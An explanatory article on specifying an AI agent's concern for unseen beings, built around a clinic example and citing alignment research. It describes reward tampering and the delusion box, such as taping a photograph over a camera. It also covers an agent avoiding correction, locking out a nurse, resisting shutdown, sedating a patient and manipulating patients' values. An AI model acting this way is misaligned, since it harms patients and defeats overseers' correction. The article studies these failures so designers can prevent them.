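# Specifying an AI agent's concern for distant or unobservable beings

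## What it means for an agent to care about beings it cannot see

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Its designers may want that goal to include the welfare of beings the agent will never meet or cannot perceive, such as patients in another building, people not yet born, animals whose feelings no instrument records, and perhaps minds in other galaxies. To specify this concern, designers must state, in a form a machine can use, which beings matter, how much they matter, and how the agent should judge their welfare. The problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. It also draws on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people.

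Suppose a care agent runs a small clinic and has 100 units of medicine to give out. Anna is in a room with a camera. Boris is next door in a room without one, but a nurse noted this morning that he had a high fever. Clara is just as ill but lives on another continent, and nothing the agent does today will affect her. The designers want the agent to care about all three.

### The terms, in the clinic

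The agent's observations are the information it receives from the world, here the camera's picture of Anna and the nurse's note. From these it builds a world model, an internal description of how the world is and how it responds to actions. The model includes a guess about how Boris feels now and how he would feel after 50 units. His wellbeing is a latent variable, meaning the agent infers it and never observes it directly. Anna's wellbeing is latent too, because the camera shows her face but not her pain. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) points out that human values are also about latent variables. People care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from light and sound, and they want others to actually be happy, not just look happy.

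A utility function ranks outcomes by number. An idealised agent follows the rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives as the slogan of expected utility theory: "choose the act with the highest expected utility". "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, each counted according to its probability. For the clinic, a simple utility function is

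$$U = w_A W_A + w_B W_B + w_C W_C$$

where each $W$ is one person's welfare and each $w$ is a caring weight, the number that multiplies that person's welfare. A weight of zero is indifference. A negative weight is hostility, because the agent then gains when the person suffers.

A reward function, by contrast, turns what happens during training into a number, and training adjusts the agent to raise that number. Suppose the clinic's designers reward the agent whenever software detects less pain in a patient's face on camera. They want the agent to care about the patients' welfare, which is the reward target. But the reward they wrote tracks Anna's expression and leaves Boris out, so an agent that pursued it faithfully would give Anna everything. This difference between what an objective rewards and what its designers wanted is a misspecification.

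A mistake like the one that deprives Boris of his treatment could affect far more lives if a very powerful agent made it, so this subject overlaps with the study of suffering risks, or s-risks. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines an s-risk as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. An outcome can qualify even if most lives in it aren't bad. The paper cites an estimate that a single star could support $10^{25}$ minds. If one in a billion of those lived in misery, the victims would outnumber today's human population more than a million times over.

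### Four ways of being out of sight

Clara is far away in space, and a child born in the clinic's town in 2100 is far away in time. The agent's actions could in principle reach either of them, through a parcel or a polluted river, but it would learn little or nothing about the result. The obstacle is mostly the agent's ignorance of its effects, which better forecasting or slower, more careful tracing would reduce.

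Some other beings are beyond the agent's causal influence, such as people in a galaxy so remote that light from Earth will never reach it. The dead are another example. Nothing done now affects how an ancient Egyptian's life went, although ancient Egypt still affects the present through its tombs and texts.

Anna shows that a being can be in plain view and still have a hidden inner state. Wentworth's example is a smiling face that may be a rictus grin. A sharper camera would not show which it is, because the same picture fits both. It is easier to learn the inner state of a patient who can talk than that of a fish, or of a computer program that might or might not feel anything.

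An agent may also believe in beings that do not exist. Suppose a clerk entered Anna twice, once under her maiden name, and the world model now contains a fourth patient, "Dora", with a fever and a claim on 30 units. Correcting the register removes Dora. Wentworth's example of ghosts is harder. A person who values the happiness of ghosts wants them actually to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, correcting the records doesn't settle what a helpful AI should do about that wish. The pointers problem is Wentworth's name for the question of which things in the world, if any, a latent variable stands for.

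A being can fall under several of these headings, as a fish in the year 2100 does. Keeping the headings separate is still useful, because a camera in Boris's room would help Boris a great deal but do little for the fish and nothing for the ghost.

### How a weight of 1,000 can change nothing

Let welfare run from 0 to 100. Without treatment, Anna would be at 50 and Boris at 20. Clara is at 30 whatever the agent does.

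| Choice | Anna | Boris | Clara | Total, all weights 1 | Total, Clara's weight 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anna | 90 | 20 | 30 | 140 | 30,110 |
| 50 units each | 80 | 60 | 30 | 170 | 30,140 |
| All to Boris | 50 | 75 | 30 | 155 | 30,125 |

Raising Clara's weight a thousandfold makes the totals enormous and leaves the decision alone. Splitting the medicine beats giving it all to Boris by 15 points in both columns, and beats giving it all to Anna by 30. The algebra is short. For two actions $a$ and $b$,

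$$EU(a) - EU(b) = \sum_i w_i \left( E[W_i \mid a] - E[W_i \mid b] \right)$$

and Clara's bracket is zero, so her weight multiplies nothing. Uncertainty about her makes no difference either. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to be at 30 or at 90, her expected welfare is 60 under every choice and still cancels.

Philosophers call the underlying property separability. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) defines it for whole populations as the condition that $X$ together with a shared group $Z$ is better than $Y$ together with $Z$ exactly when $X$ is better than $Y$. Any objective that adds up separate contributions from each individual has this property.

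Because of this cancellation, caring about unseen beings takes little computation. Wentworth observes that an agent can maximise its utility function without computing all of it, as long as it knows how utility changes with the things its actions influence. It can therefore value the happiness of someone it has never thought about. But the cancellation also keeps this concern from showing in the agent's behaviour. Agents that give Clara a weight of 0, 1, 1,000 or −1,000 all split the medicine between Anna and Boris in the same way, so a tester who watches them for a year will not be able to tell which of them are benevolent towards Clara and which is hostile.

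The two weightings lead to different choices once the agent can help Clara. Suppose a courier now offers to fly the entire stock of medicine to her, which would raise her from 30 to 70 and leave Anna and Boris untreated. With all weights at 1, sending the stock scores 50 + 20 + 70 = 140 and splitting it between Anna and Boris scores 170, so the agent keeps splitting it. With Clara's weight at 1,000, sending it scores 70,070 and splitting it scores 30,140, so the agent sends it to Clara.

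The agent may ship the medicine even if there is no courier, because its choice depends on what it believes. If it gives the delivery a probability $p$ of arriving, and the medicine is lost otherwise, shipping wins once $40{,}000p$ exceeds the 70 points that Anna and Boris lose, which is at any probability above about 1 in 570. An agent that puts a heavy weight on Clara and slightly overestimates the chance of delivery would abandon two patients for a courier that does not exist.

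Clara's term can also affect the agent's decision without any causal route to her, if the agent treats its own choice as evidence about her. For example, a copy of the agent's program might run her clinic and probably choose the same way. A distant being changes what an additive agent does only if the agent can influence that being, believes it can, or treats its own choice as evidence about that being.

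That result depends on the objective being additive. An objective might instead aim only to keep the gap between the best-off and worst-off person small. If only Anna and Boris count, splitting is best and leaves a gap of 20. If Clara counts too, splitting leaves a gap of 50 and giving everything to Boris leaves a gap of 45, so Boris gets everything. Counting Clara changes the decision even though her own life stays the same.

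When every option contains the same people, an average ranks options just as a sum does, so Clara's welfare doesn't affect the ranking. But when a choice affects who exists, people the agent cannot reach can change the ranking. Suppose the clinic could offer a fertility treatment that leads to a child with welfare 50. Anna and Boris average 70 after treatment, so the child lowers the average to 63.3 and the fertility treatment looks bad. If there are also 100 unreachable strangers at welfare 30, the child raises the average from 30.8 to 31.0, and the fertility treatment looks good.

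Many philosophers object to averaging, typically on the grounds that whether to have a baby should not depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) extend the objection to aliens in galaxies too distant to exchange messages with us within a lifetime, who seem to them no more relevant than the Egyptians. They don't insist on separability, the principle that a choice should not depend on the welfare of those it doesn't affect, in every case. They allow that inequality between people who trade with each other or share a political community might reasonably count.

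Tarsney and Thomas prove that when the unaffected population is large enough, average utilitarianism ranks options like a view on which a new life is an improvement only if its welfare exceeds that population's average. To make decisions about new lives, an agent that maximizes average welfare would therefore need to estimate the welfare of countless beings nobody has observed. An agent that maximizes total welfare doesn't need that estimate. This is a good engineering reason to prefer the total, though it doesn't show that the total is morally correct.

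### Reward trains the agent; it may not become the goal

Few modern AI systems contain hand-set weights for how much they care about each being. Instead, designers write a reward function, and training produces some pattern of behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether the agent ends up wanting what the reward measured.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard introduction to reinforcement learning (training by reward), states that "the agent always learns to maximize its reward". The designer's task is then to choose the right reward. The chapter warns that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces as well as for winning may learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

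Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects this picture for a large family of training methods. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot's habits of spotting and binning rubbish grow stronger. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but thoughts about the button have not driven its past behaviour, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. He also denies that selecting for high reward must produce agents that value reward. If the goal in training is also the only red object, selecting for high reward equally selects for agents that reach red things.

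The same point applies to the training clinic. Suppose every room had a camera. An agent that wants patients to be well, one that wants faces on camera to look calm, and one that wants a high reward would all have earned the same score. If they were then put in charge of Boris, only the first would have a reason of its own to treat him. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

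Experiments show that agents can learn a goal other than the intended one, at least in small systems. In a well-known case, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object first and a different one afterwards. They then gave each agent choices between pairs of objects, including shapes and a colour that none had met in training. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage also survived the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. These were tiny networks in toy mazes, so the percentages are weak evidence about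 large language models. The result is still evidence against the idea that the latest reward function alone determines an agent's goal.

Newer evidence suggests that some systems do attend to reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used successive snapshots of an OpenAI model from its reward training, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents about the grader, the process that assigns reward. One copy's documents described the grader as favouring one coding style and another authority, such as the user or the company's leadership, as favouring the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Later snapshots followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did. In a further test, where finishing a task meant breaking a promise, the late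 snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

This weakens any confident claim that reward never becomes a goal. It does not refute Turner outright, because he was denying that agents would come to value reward chiefly for itself, and the measure also picks up models that please the grader to achieve some other aim. The dispute is hard to settle because, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains, reward-seeking, a set of learned habits and almost any long-term goal can all produce behaviour that scores well in training.

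Clara's case is worse than Boris's. A reward term that stays the same whatever the agent does cannot lead training to favour one action over another, just as it gave the finished agent no reason to choose differently. Multiplying the term by 1,000 does not change this. Any concern the agent acquires for Clara must come from elsewhere, such as training cases in which the agent can affect someone like her, and the designer has to hope that this concern carries over to Clara.

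### The designer's decisions

The choices come in a rough order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. For example, nobody can set a weight for Boris before deciding what in the world the agent should treat as Boris.

1. The designer picks what the reward is computed from: the camera's picture, the agent's own estimate of how Boris feels, or a person's judgement.
2. The objective needs a way to refer to the right beings, and a rule for the medicine set aside for Dora when she turns out not to exist.
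3. Someone must supply the information about what is good for the patients, and the people who supply it may be unable to see Boris or Clara either.
4. The designer may imitate human sympathy or write the concern down as an explicit rule.
5. Each being then needs a caring weight, possibly zero, and the designer chooses between a sum, an average and some other way of combining them.
6. A limit may be needed on how far a tiny chance of helping Clara, or a crowd of a trillion Claras, can pull medicine away from the ward.
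7. The designer has to look for ways in which training or conflict could turn a positive weight negative.
8. Last comes the question of what the agent will do if one of the earlier answers is wrong, and whether that error costs a few doses of medicine or produces suffering on an astronomical scale.

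## Choosing what the reward is computed from

The clinic's designers could score the agent on the camera's picture, which software can read directly, or on the agent's world model, which includes Boris as well as Anna. An agent scored on the picture has a reason to improve the picture, whether by treating Anna or in some other way.

### A photograph over the lens

Suppose the clinic's 100 units are now a budget that can buy medicine or anything else in the storeroom. Health runs from 0 to 1, and Anna and Boris are both ill, at 0.2. A full course of treatment costs 60 units and raises a patient's health to 0.9, while a short course costs 40 units and raises it to 0.6. Software converts a camera's picture of Anna into a score, which matches her health as long as the lens is clear. For 5 units, the agent can print a photograph of Anna in good health and tape it over the lens. The score then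 rises to 1.0, while her health stays at 0.2.

| Plan | Units spent | Anna's health | Boris's health | Camera score | Total health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full course for Anna | 60 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Full course for Anna, short course for Boris | 100 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Photograph | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Photograph, full course for Boris | 65 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

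An agent that maximises the camera score tapes up the photograph. It then has 95 units left, more than enough to treat Boris fully, but treating him leaves the score at 1.0. If the designers add even a tiny penalty for using supplies, to discourage waste, the agent leaves Boris untreated. He does no better if the agent never thinks of the photograph, because the score with a clear lens is 0.9 whether or not he gets his short course.

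A camera in Boris's room would include him in the reward, but the agent could tape a photograph over that lens too. Covering both cameras would use 10 units and score 2.0 in total, while spending the whole budget on treatment would score 1.5. If the designers banned tape, they would still have to think of posters, mirrors, make-up and every other way to produce the right picture, and the agent would gain by finding one they missed.

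### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied a general version of this trick. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent modify its inputs before they reach it. The world produces an observation $o^e_t$ at time $t$, and the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

where the agent chooses the function $d_t$ as part of its action. At the start, $d$ changes nothing. The taped photograph is a crude $d$ that returns the same picture however Anna looks.

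Their agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what an agent of unlimited skill would do. In this setting the agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so an agent with a delusion box can set the reward to 1, the maximum.

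An agent that isn't sure the box exists may still use it. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to having one, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, since no world pays more than 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

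When the clinic agent treats Anna honestly, $\bar r = 0.9$ and the threshold is about 0.91. If the best treatment only got her to 0.5, the threshold would fall to 0.67. A doubtful agent will therefore turn to faking the task sooner when the real task is harder.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. If an agent's goal is defined by what it observes, it can fake the shortest run of observations that counts as success. If it scores points for predicting its next observation, it can feed itself a predictable stream. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because output it wrote itself teaches it nothing about the world. Seeking knowledge doesn't make it a good carer, since it might learn as much from Anna's decline as from her recovery. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that these are careful arguments, not full proofs.

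They also considered agents whose programs the environment can rewrite. In a simplified case, the best reward-maximising agent behaves the same way as an agent that only wants to preserve its own code, because once the box guarantees full reward, the remaining threat is that something will change the agent. In the clinic, an agent with a taped lens might spend its other 95 units on locks to keep out the nurse who would take the photograph down.

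### Scoring the world model instead

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, begins with the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He cares about their happiness and judges it by his mental model of them. Watching a film doesn't mislead him about the dogs, because he knows the film's world is make-believe. He proposes that artificial agents compute utility the same way, in two steps.

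The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history $h$, the record of all its actions and observations:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q \; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $q$ is a candidate program for the environment, and $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that this program would produce the recorded observations in response to the recorded actions. The prior probability $\rho(q) = 2^{-|q|}$ halves with every extra bit of program length. The agent adopts as its world model the program $q_0$ that has the highest product of these two probabilities.

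Suppose the agent tapes the photograph over the lens and the picture immediately shows a healthy face. One model treats the picture as accurate, which requires a sudden recovery, and gives that a probability of 0.01. Another model includes the effect of covering the lens with a photograph. It gives the new picture a probability of 1, but it is three bits longer, which divides its prior by 8. Multiplying each model's relative prior by its probability for the new picture gives 0.01 for the first and 0.125 for the second, so the agent adopts the longer model and concludes that Anna is still ill. It can do so only because its history includes its actions, and therefore the taping, as well as the pictures.

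The second step computes utility from the model's internal states:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Each $z$ is one way the hidden states might have turned out, and the agent averages over them. Suppose the nurse's note leaves an 80% chance that Boris is still at 0.2 and a 20% chance that he has recovered to 0.9. Untreated, he contributes $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.34$, and a short course raises this to 0.66. The photograph alone is now worth 0.54, and the photograph with a full course for Boris is worth 1.1. A full course for Anna and a short one for Boris is worth 1.56, the highest value possible within the budget, so the agent spends 40 units on Boris even though it has never seen him.

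The designers have to write $u_{q_0}$ before the agent has learned $q_0$. Hibbard proposes giving the agent specifications, such as a patient's name, address and photograph, which it matches to structures in the model once it has one. The agent would first spend a training period learning about its environment, then switch to its permanent utility function. If nothing in the model matches a specification, the agent fails or keeps looking. The designers therefore need some advance knowledge of the environment, and Hibbard thinks designers of agents for the physical world will have enough.

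### Why Hibbard's agent keeps its view clear

Hibbard tests the idea on two small artificial worlds. The first contains three true-or-false variables, which run through a fixed cycle except for a 1% chance at each step that one of them flips. The agent observes two of the variables and earns utility when its action matches the third, which it never observes. It also has switches that let it set its own observations to any values.

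A blind guess earns 0.5 on average. The visible variables let the agent predict the hidden one much better than that, so faking them would deprive it of information and gain it nothing. It could try to track the cycle from memory, but the random flips would gradually make its predictions less accurate. After 69 steps without looking, the chance that at least one flip has occurred is about half. Hibbard proves that this agent will not use the switches.

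In the second world, the agent can observe a variable and earns utility when its previous action matches it. The variable occasionally changes at random, and the agent can again overwrite what it observes. Utility depends on the variable in the agent's model, so an agent that faked its observations would have to guess the variable's value. If utility depended on the observations instead, the agent would have a reason to fake them. Hibbard offers this as another case in which a model-based utility function avoids self-delusion.

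A clear view from a camera can help a patient it doesn't film. Suppose one dose is left, and the agent knows that exactly one of Anna and Boris will relapse tonight, with equal probability. The dose would raise the relapsed patient from 0.2 to 0.9 and do nothing for the other. If the agent can see Anna clearly, it learns which patient relapsed and gains 0.7. If a photograph covers the lens, it has to guess, and its expected gain is 0.35.

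An agent has an incentive to observe only if the information is useful. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard notes that an agent that has fully learned a deterministic environment has no further need to observe it. Similarly, the agent has no reason to find out how Clara is if nothing it learns could change what it does for her. Hibbard also acknowledges that the paper gives examples of agents that avoid self-delusion but doesn't prove that any broad class of agents will.

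A model-based agent whose utility depends on people's own judgements can still find an unwelcome way to raise it. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, warns that such an agent would have a motive to make people's values easier to satisfy. It might, for example, persuade Anna that a fever is nothing to complain about. He proposes that the agent should judge future states by the values people hold now. He also limits the list of people who count to those who exist now, so that the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easily pleased. But this leaves a child born in 2100 off the list until somebody updates it.

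### Which designs give a reason to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) presents a more general way to check designs, using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams show an agent's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and the quantity the agent maximises, with arrows for causal influence. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. If every path from that thing to the reward runs through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to get better information.

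For the camera reward, one path runs from treatment to Anna's health, then to the picture, then to the reward. Another runs from the tape to the picture to the reward, bypassing Anna's health. If utility instead depends on Anna's health as the agent's current model predicts it, the direct path from picture to utility disappears. The picture then matters only because it informs the agent's next treatment decision, which gives the agent a reason to keep the lens clean. The diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, since an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another.

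Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function's inputs, such as by taping a picture to a camera lens, from tampering with the function itself, such as by editing the scoring software. They illustrate both with a grid on which the agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area.

In the version with a camera, the agent can visit a tile that adds a fake diamond to its view. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to the lens. It scores highest by covering its view with them and then going to look at the goal area. This blocks some of the agent's own sight, which is a mild deterrent. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could blind it without losing any of its own sight.

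In the version with editable software, the reward function starts out wrongly favouring rocks, and visiting the user corrects it. An agent that maximises the reward it receives changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds are both rewarded, then collects both. One remedy is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function. If it also foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though no correction will come, it neither avoids the user nor changes the settings, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

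| What the agent maximises | Incentive, on the assumptions Everitt and colleagues make |
|---|---|
| Reward as it arrives | May tamper with the reward function or its inputs |
| Outcomes judged by its current reward function, foreseeing later changes | May preserve that function and avoid correction |
| Outcomes judged by its current reward function, ignoring later changes | None to influence the function |
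| The intended reward, inferred from people's feedback | Only to make the feedback more informative |
| Reward computed from its beliefs, foreseeing changes to its predictive model | May preserve that model |
| Reward computed from its beliefs, ignoring changes to its predictive model | None to influence that model |

These results depend on conditions that may fail in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If an agent could win allies by showing them a friendlier reward function, it would have a reason to rewrite its own. An incentive to get better information can also cause harm, and the paper mentions an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Preventing tampering also doesn't fix a badly chosen reward. If the clinic's software scores a sleeping face highly, an agent could exploit the reward by sedating Anna all day, without touching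 the camera or the code.

The last two rows show a version of Hibbard's proposal by Everitt and colleagues. Everitt and colleagues accept that it solves input tampering if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly and those beliefs track the task. The second condition may fail for a patient who is never filmed. The agent's beliefs can contain only what it can infer from its history, and a model trained to predict future observations doesn't need to represent anything those observations won't reveal. If Boris never appears in a picture, a note or a pharmacy bill, training may leave him out of the model.

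The designers could give the reward only once the agent has clear evidence that a patient is well. That would encourage the agent to put a camera in Boris's room or send a nurse to look, and both would help him. But if no observation could reveal a being's state, the agent would never receive the reward for that being and would have no reason to try to help it.

### Utility functions for universal agents

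*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the current general theory of idealised agents with goals other than reward. It replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility function on histories of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter regard Hibbard's proposal as a special case. Continuity means, roughly, that events far enough in the future have an arbitrarily small effect on utility. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists under this condition.

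Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ gives a payoff of $1 - 1/t$. Pressing one step later is always slightly better, so no $t$ is best, and an agent that waits forever gets nothing. A care agent would have the same problem if it could always do a little more good by saving its medicine for a later, larger population.

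This utility is assigned to histories, so two worlds that give the agent the same history get the same utility, even if Boris is well in one and dying in the other. The same is true of Hibbard's formula, which averages over the hidden states that fit the history. The averaging is reasonable, because no agent can act on a difference it cannot detect. But any continuous rule for valuing histories is mathematically allowed, including one that ignores Boris, so the designers have to specify how a nurse's note relates to the patient next door.

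The theory also has to handle histories that stop, because some of the environments the agent considers predict its observations only up to a point. Wyeth and Hutter compare treating the probability left unassigned after that point as a chance that the agent dies with treating it as ignorance about what comes next. For the second reading, they explore a rule that assumes the worst continuation.

The choice of reading can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a safe action pays 1 at each step, while a risky action ends the interaction half the time and otherwise pays 2. Each step counts half as much as the one before. On the death reading, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. On the ignorance reading, the worst continuation still pays 1 per step, because the only possible payoffs are 1 and 2. Always choosing the risky action is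 then worth 4/3, which is more than the safe action's 1.

Whether a care agent has a reason to resist shutdown can depend on how its designers count the welfare of patients who outlive it. If its utility stops accumulating when its observations stop, being switched off looks as bad as losing all the welfare its patients would have had. The agent would then have a reason to resist shutdown even if another nurse could take over the ward. Wyeth and Hutter's framework lets designers assign a utility to a finished history, so they could credit the agent with the welfare it expects its patients to have afterwards. Wyeth and Hutter do not say which utility function is right, and they describe their analysis as exploratory.

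### Could the agent corrupt the model?

Hibbard's approach computes the score from the model instead of the picture, but a critic can object that the agent may be able to corrupt the model too. The agent learns the model from its history, which it partly chooses. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes explicit that a utility function defined through such a model is a function of the whole history. The agent could burn the nurse's note and stage a few reassuring scenes for itself, so that tomorrow's model represents everyone as being well. It might also edit the model directly.

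The best reply is to have the agent judge plans by its current model rather than the one it will have later. Suppose that after the staged scenes the agent would use tomorrow's model to estimate Anna's health at 1.0. If it judges today's options by tomorrow's model, it prefers the staging, at 1.0, to treating her, at 0.9. If it judges them by today's model, it predicts that staging the scenes would leave Anna at 0.2 and its future self wrong about her, so it treats her. The agent in Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* works in the second way. It fixes a model from its history so far and uses that model to evaluate every possible continuation.

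This removes the incentive for deliberate self-deception, but an agent that values outcomes by today's model may protect that model from improvement, as the table's second-to-last row indicates. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a standard picture in which beliefs change within a fixed world model, and notes that real agents can also revise the model itself. What should happen to an agent's values after such a revision is a separate problem.

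In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a predictive model stores 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that interprets the numbers as before would now encourage the opposite behaviour. If the two states were "Boris is well" and "Boris is ill", the agent would start being rewarded for his illness.

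A model can also be wrong without anyone having tampered with it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the method needs an accurate model, but replies that inaccurate models cause serious failures much simpler than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only model-based utility has this weakness, since every agent that plans needs a decent model. It is less reassuring for unobservable beings, because a mistake about whether fish suffer, unlike the immediately obvious mistake about the pistol, could guide an agent for centuries without producing any surprising observations.

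### Judging a reward by the behaviour it trains

The agents in these arguments maximise reward or utility by definition, but trained agents may not. Turner describes reward as strengthening whatever computations led up to it. He argues that designers should therefore judge a reward function by the behaviour it trains, rather than read it as a statement of the goal.

By that test, the camera reward might be good. If the training clinic has no tape and no photographs, treating Anna is the only thing that raises the score, so training strengthens the habit of treating her. In a clinic with a printer and a roll of tape, the same reward might train something else, such as taping a photograph over the lens. The designers also can't judge what a picture is worth from the picture alone, because a dark frame could mean that Anna is asleep with the light off or that something is covering the lens.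 They have to ask what the agent can do in its surroundings and which of those actions would produce a high-scoring picture.

Everitt and colleagues offer a reply that holds even if Turner is right about how training works. They remark that competence often precedes comprehension, so an agent can exploit its reward without understanding it. Suppose the clinic agent, trying things at random, covers the lens with a photograph. It receives a reward of 1.0 instead of the 0.9 that treatment would have brought, and training strengthens whatever led it to do that. After enough repetitions, it has a habit of covering the lens without ever having planned to get reward.

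Another reply is that some trained agents do seem to pursue reward, as the experiments on snapshots of an OpenAI model suggest. Such an agent could learn to treat patients in a clinic without tape and then, in a new clinic, work out on its own what a photograph would do. Everitt and colleagues don't settle how likely this is, because they analyze only the training objective and not the goals the trained agent ends up with.

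Designers therefore have good reason both to remove the incentive to tamper and to test what the agent learned. Removing the incentive matters most if the agent turns out to pursue its reward, but testing matters either way. The tests should include clinics where tape is available and the agent has reason to think nobody will check.

Turner's test also suggests a way to help Boris without a second camera or a reward based on the agent's beliefs. In a simulated clinic, the designers know every patient's health exactly, so they can compute the reward from the true state of all the patients while showing the agent only Anna. Taping the lens then brings no reward, and training favours an agent that reads the nurse's notes and sends medicine next door. This habit may not carry over to a real ward. The simulation also contains only the beings its designers thought to include, and it records their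 welfare only in a form the designers knew how to specify.

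## Defining the beings the reward refers to

Hibbard's agent finds Boris in its world model by matching a name, an address and a photograph. This method works for a patient the designers can describe, but not for "anyone in pain", because the designers would have to specify how pain is represented in a model the agent hasn't learned yet. The method also doesn't specify what the agent should do about a being that someone cares for but that never existed.

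### Values defined inside a person's world model

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth models a person as an expected-utility maximiser whose world model is a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Take Ruth, who founded the clinic. In her graph an infection causes a fever, and the fever causes both Boris's pain and the nurse's note. Ruth reads the note and infers the rest. She picks the action $a$ that maximises

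$$E[\,u(Z) \mid do(a)\,]$$

Here $Z$ is all the variables in Ruth's graph, most of them latent, and $do(a)$ means that she takes action $a$ rather than just learning that it happened. Her utility $u$ depends on Boris's pain and not on the note, so she would still want him treated if the nurse forgot to write one.

Ruth's graph also covers people she has never thought about. Wentworth explains this with lazy evaluation, a programming technique in which a program stores a rule for producing data and runs it only when it needs the result. Ruth's model might contain the rule that every village has households, every household has members, and every member is happy to some degree. If her utility adds up everyone's happiness, it includes a fisherman in a village she has never heard of. She doesn't need to compute his happiness, for the same reason that Clara's welfare cancelled out of the clinic's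 decisions. If someone later asks Ruth to pay for a well in his village, the rule adds him to her model, and she cares about him without having changed her values. A register of names couldn't extend her concern to someone it didn't list, which is a reason for designers to define concern by a general rule.

To help the fisherman on Ruth's behalf, an AI has to solve the pointers problem for "happiness", a variable in her model. It must work out which functions of which variables in its own model, if any, correspond to that variable. One variable of Ruth's might match a complicated function of thousands of cell states. Wentworth adds that nobody has a good account of what "correspond" means here, although some matches clearly exist. For example, an alien with a very different world model could still notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees.

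### Ruth's model or the agent's

Suppose Ruth learned her medicine from very old books. She thinks fevers are "bad-air sickness", which airing the room cures 80% of the time and antibiotics cure 10%. The agent's model contains bacteria instead. It predicts a 90% chance that antibiotics will clear Boris's infection and a 5% chance that airing the room will.

If the agent plans with Ruth's model, it opens the window and Boris probably stays ill. If it plans with its own model, it predicts the effects of antibiotics well but can't assign them any utility, because Ruth's utility is a function of bad-air sickness and the agent's model has no such variable. Wentworth describes this as a dilemma. Programming a better model into the agent solves the problem only if designers can also express Ruth's values in that model's variables.

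Abram Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), illustrates the problem with scoring each plan by whether Ruth ends up believing that the sickness has gone. People talk about depression as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce each other. If people could only think of it as one thing, and an AI modelled the separate phenomena without any variable joining them, the AI might try to convince people that their depression was cured. It might also fall back on their cruder model and treat the depression badly.

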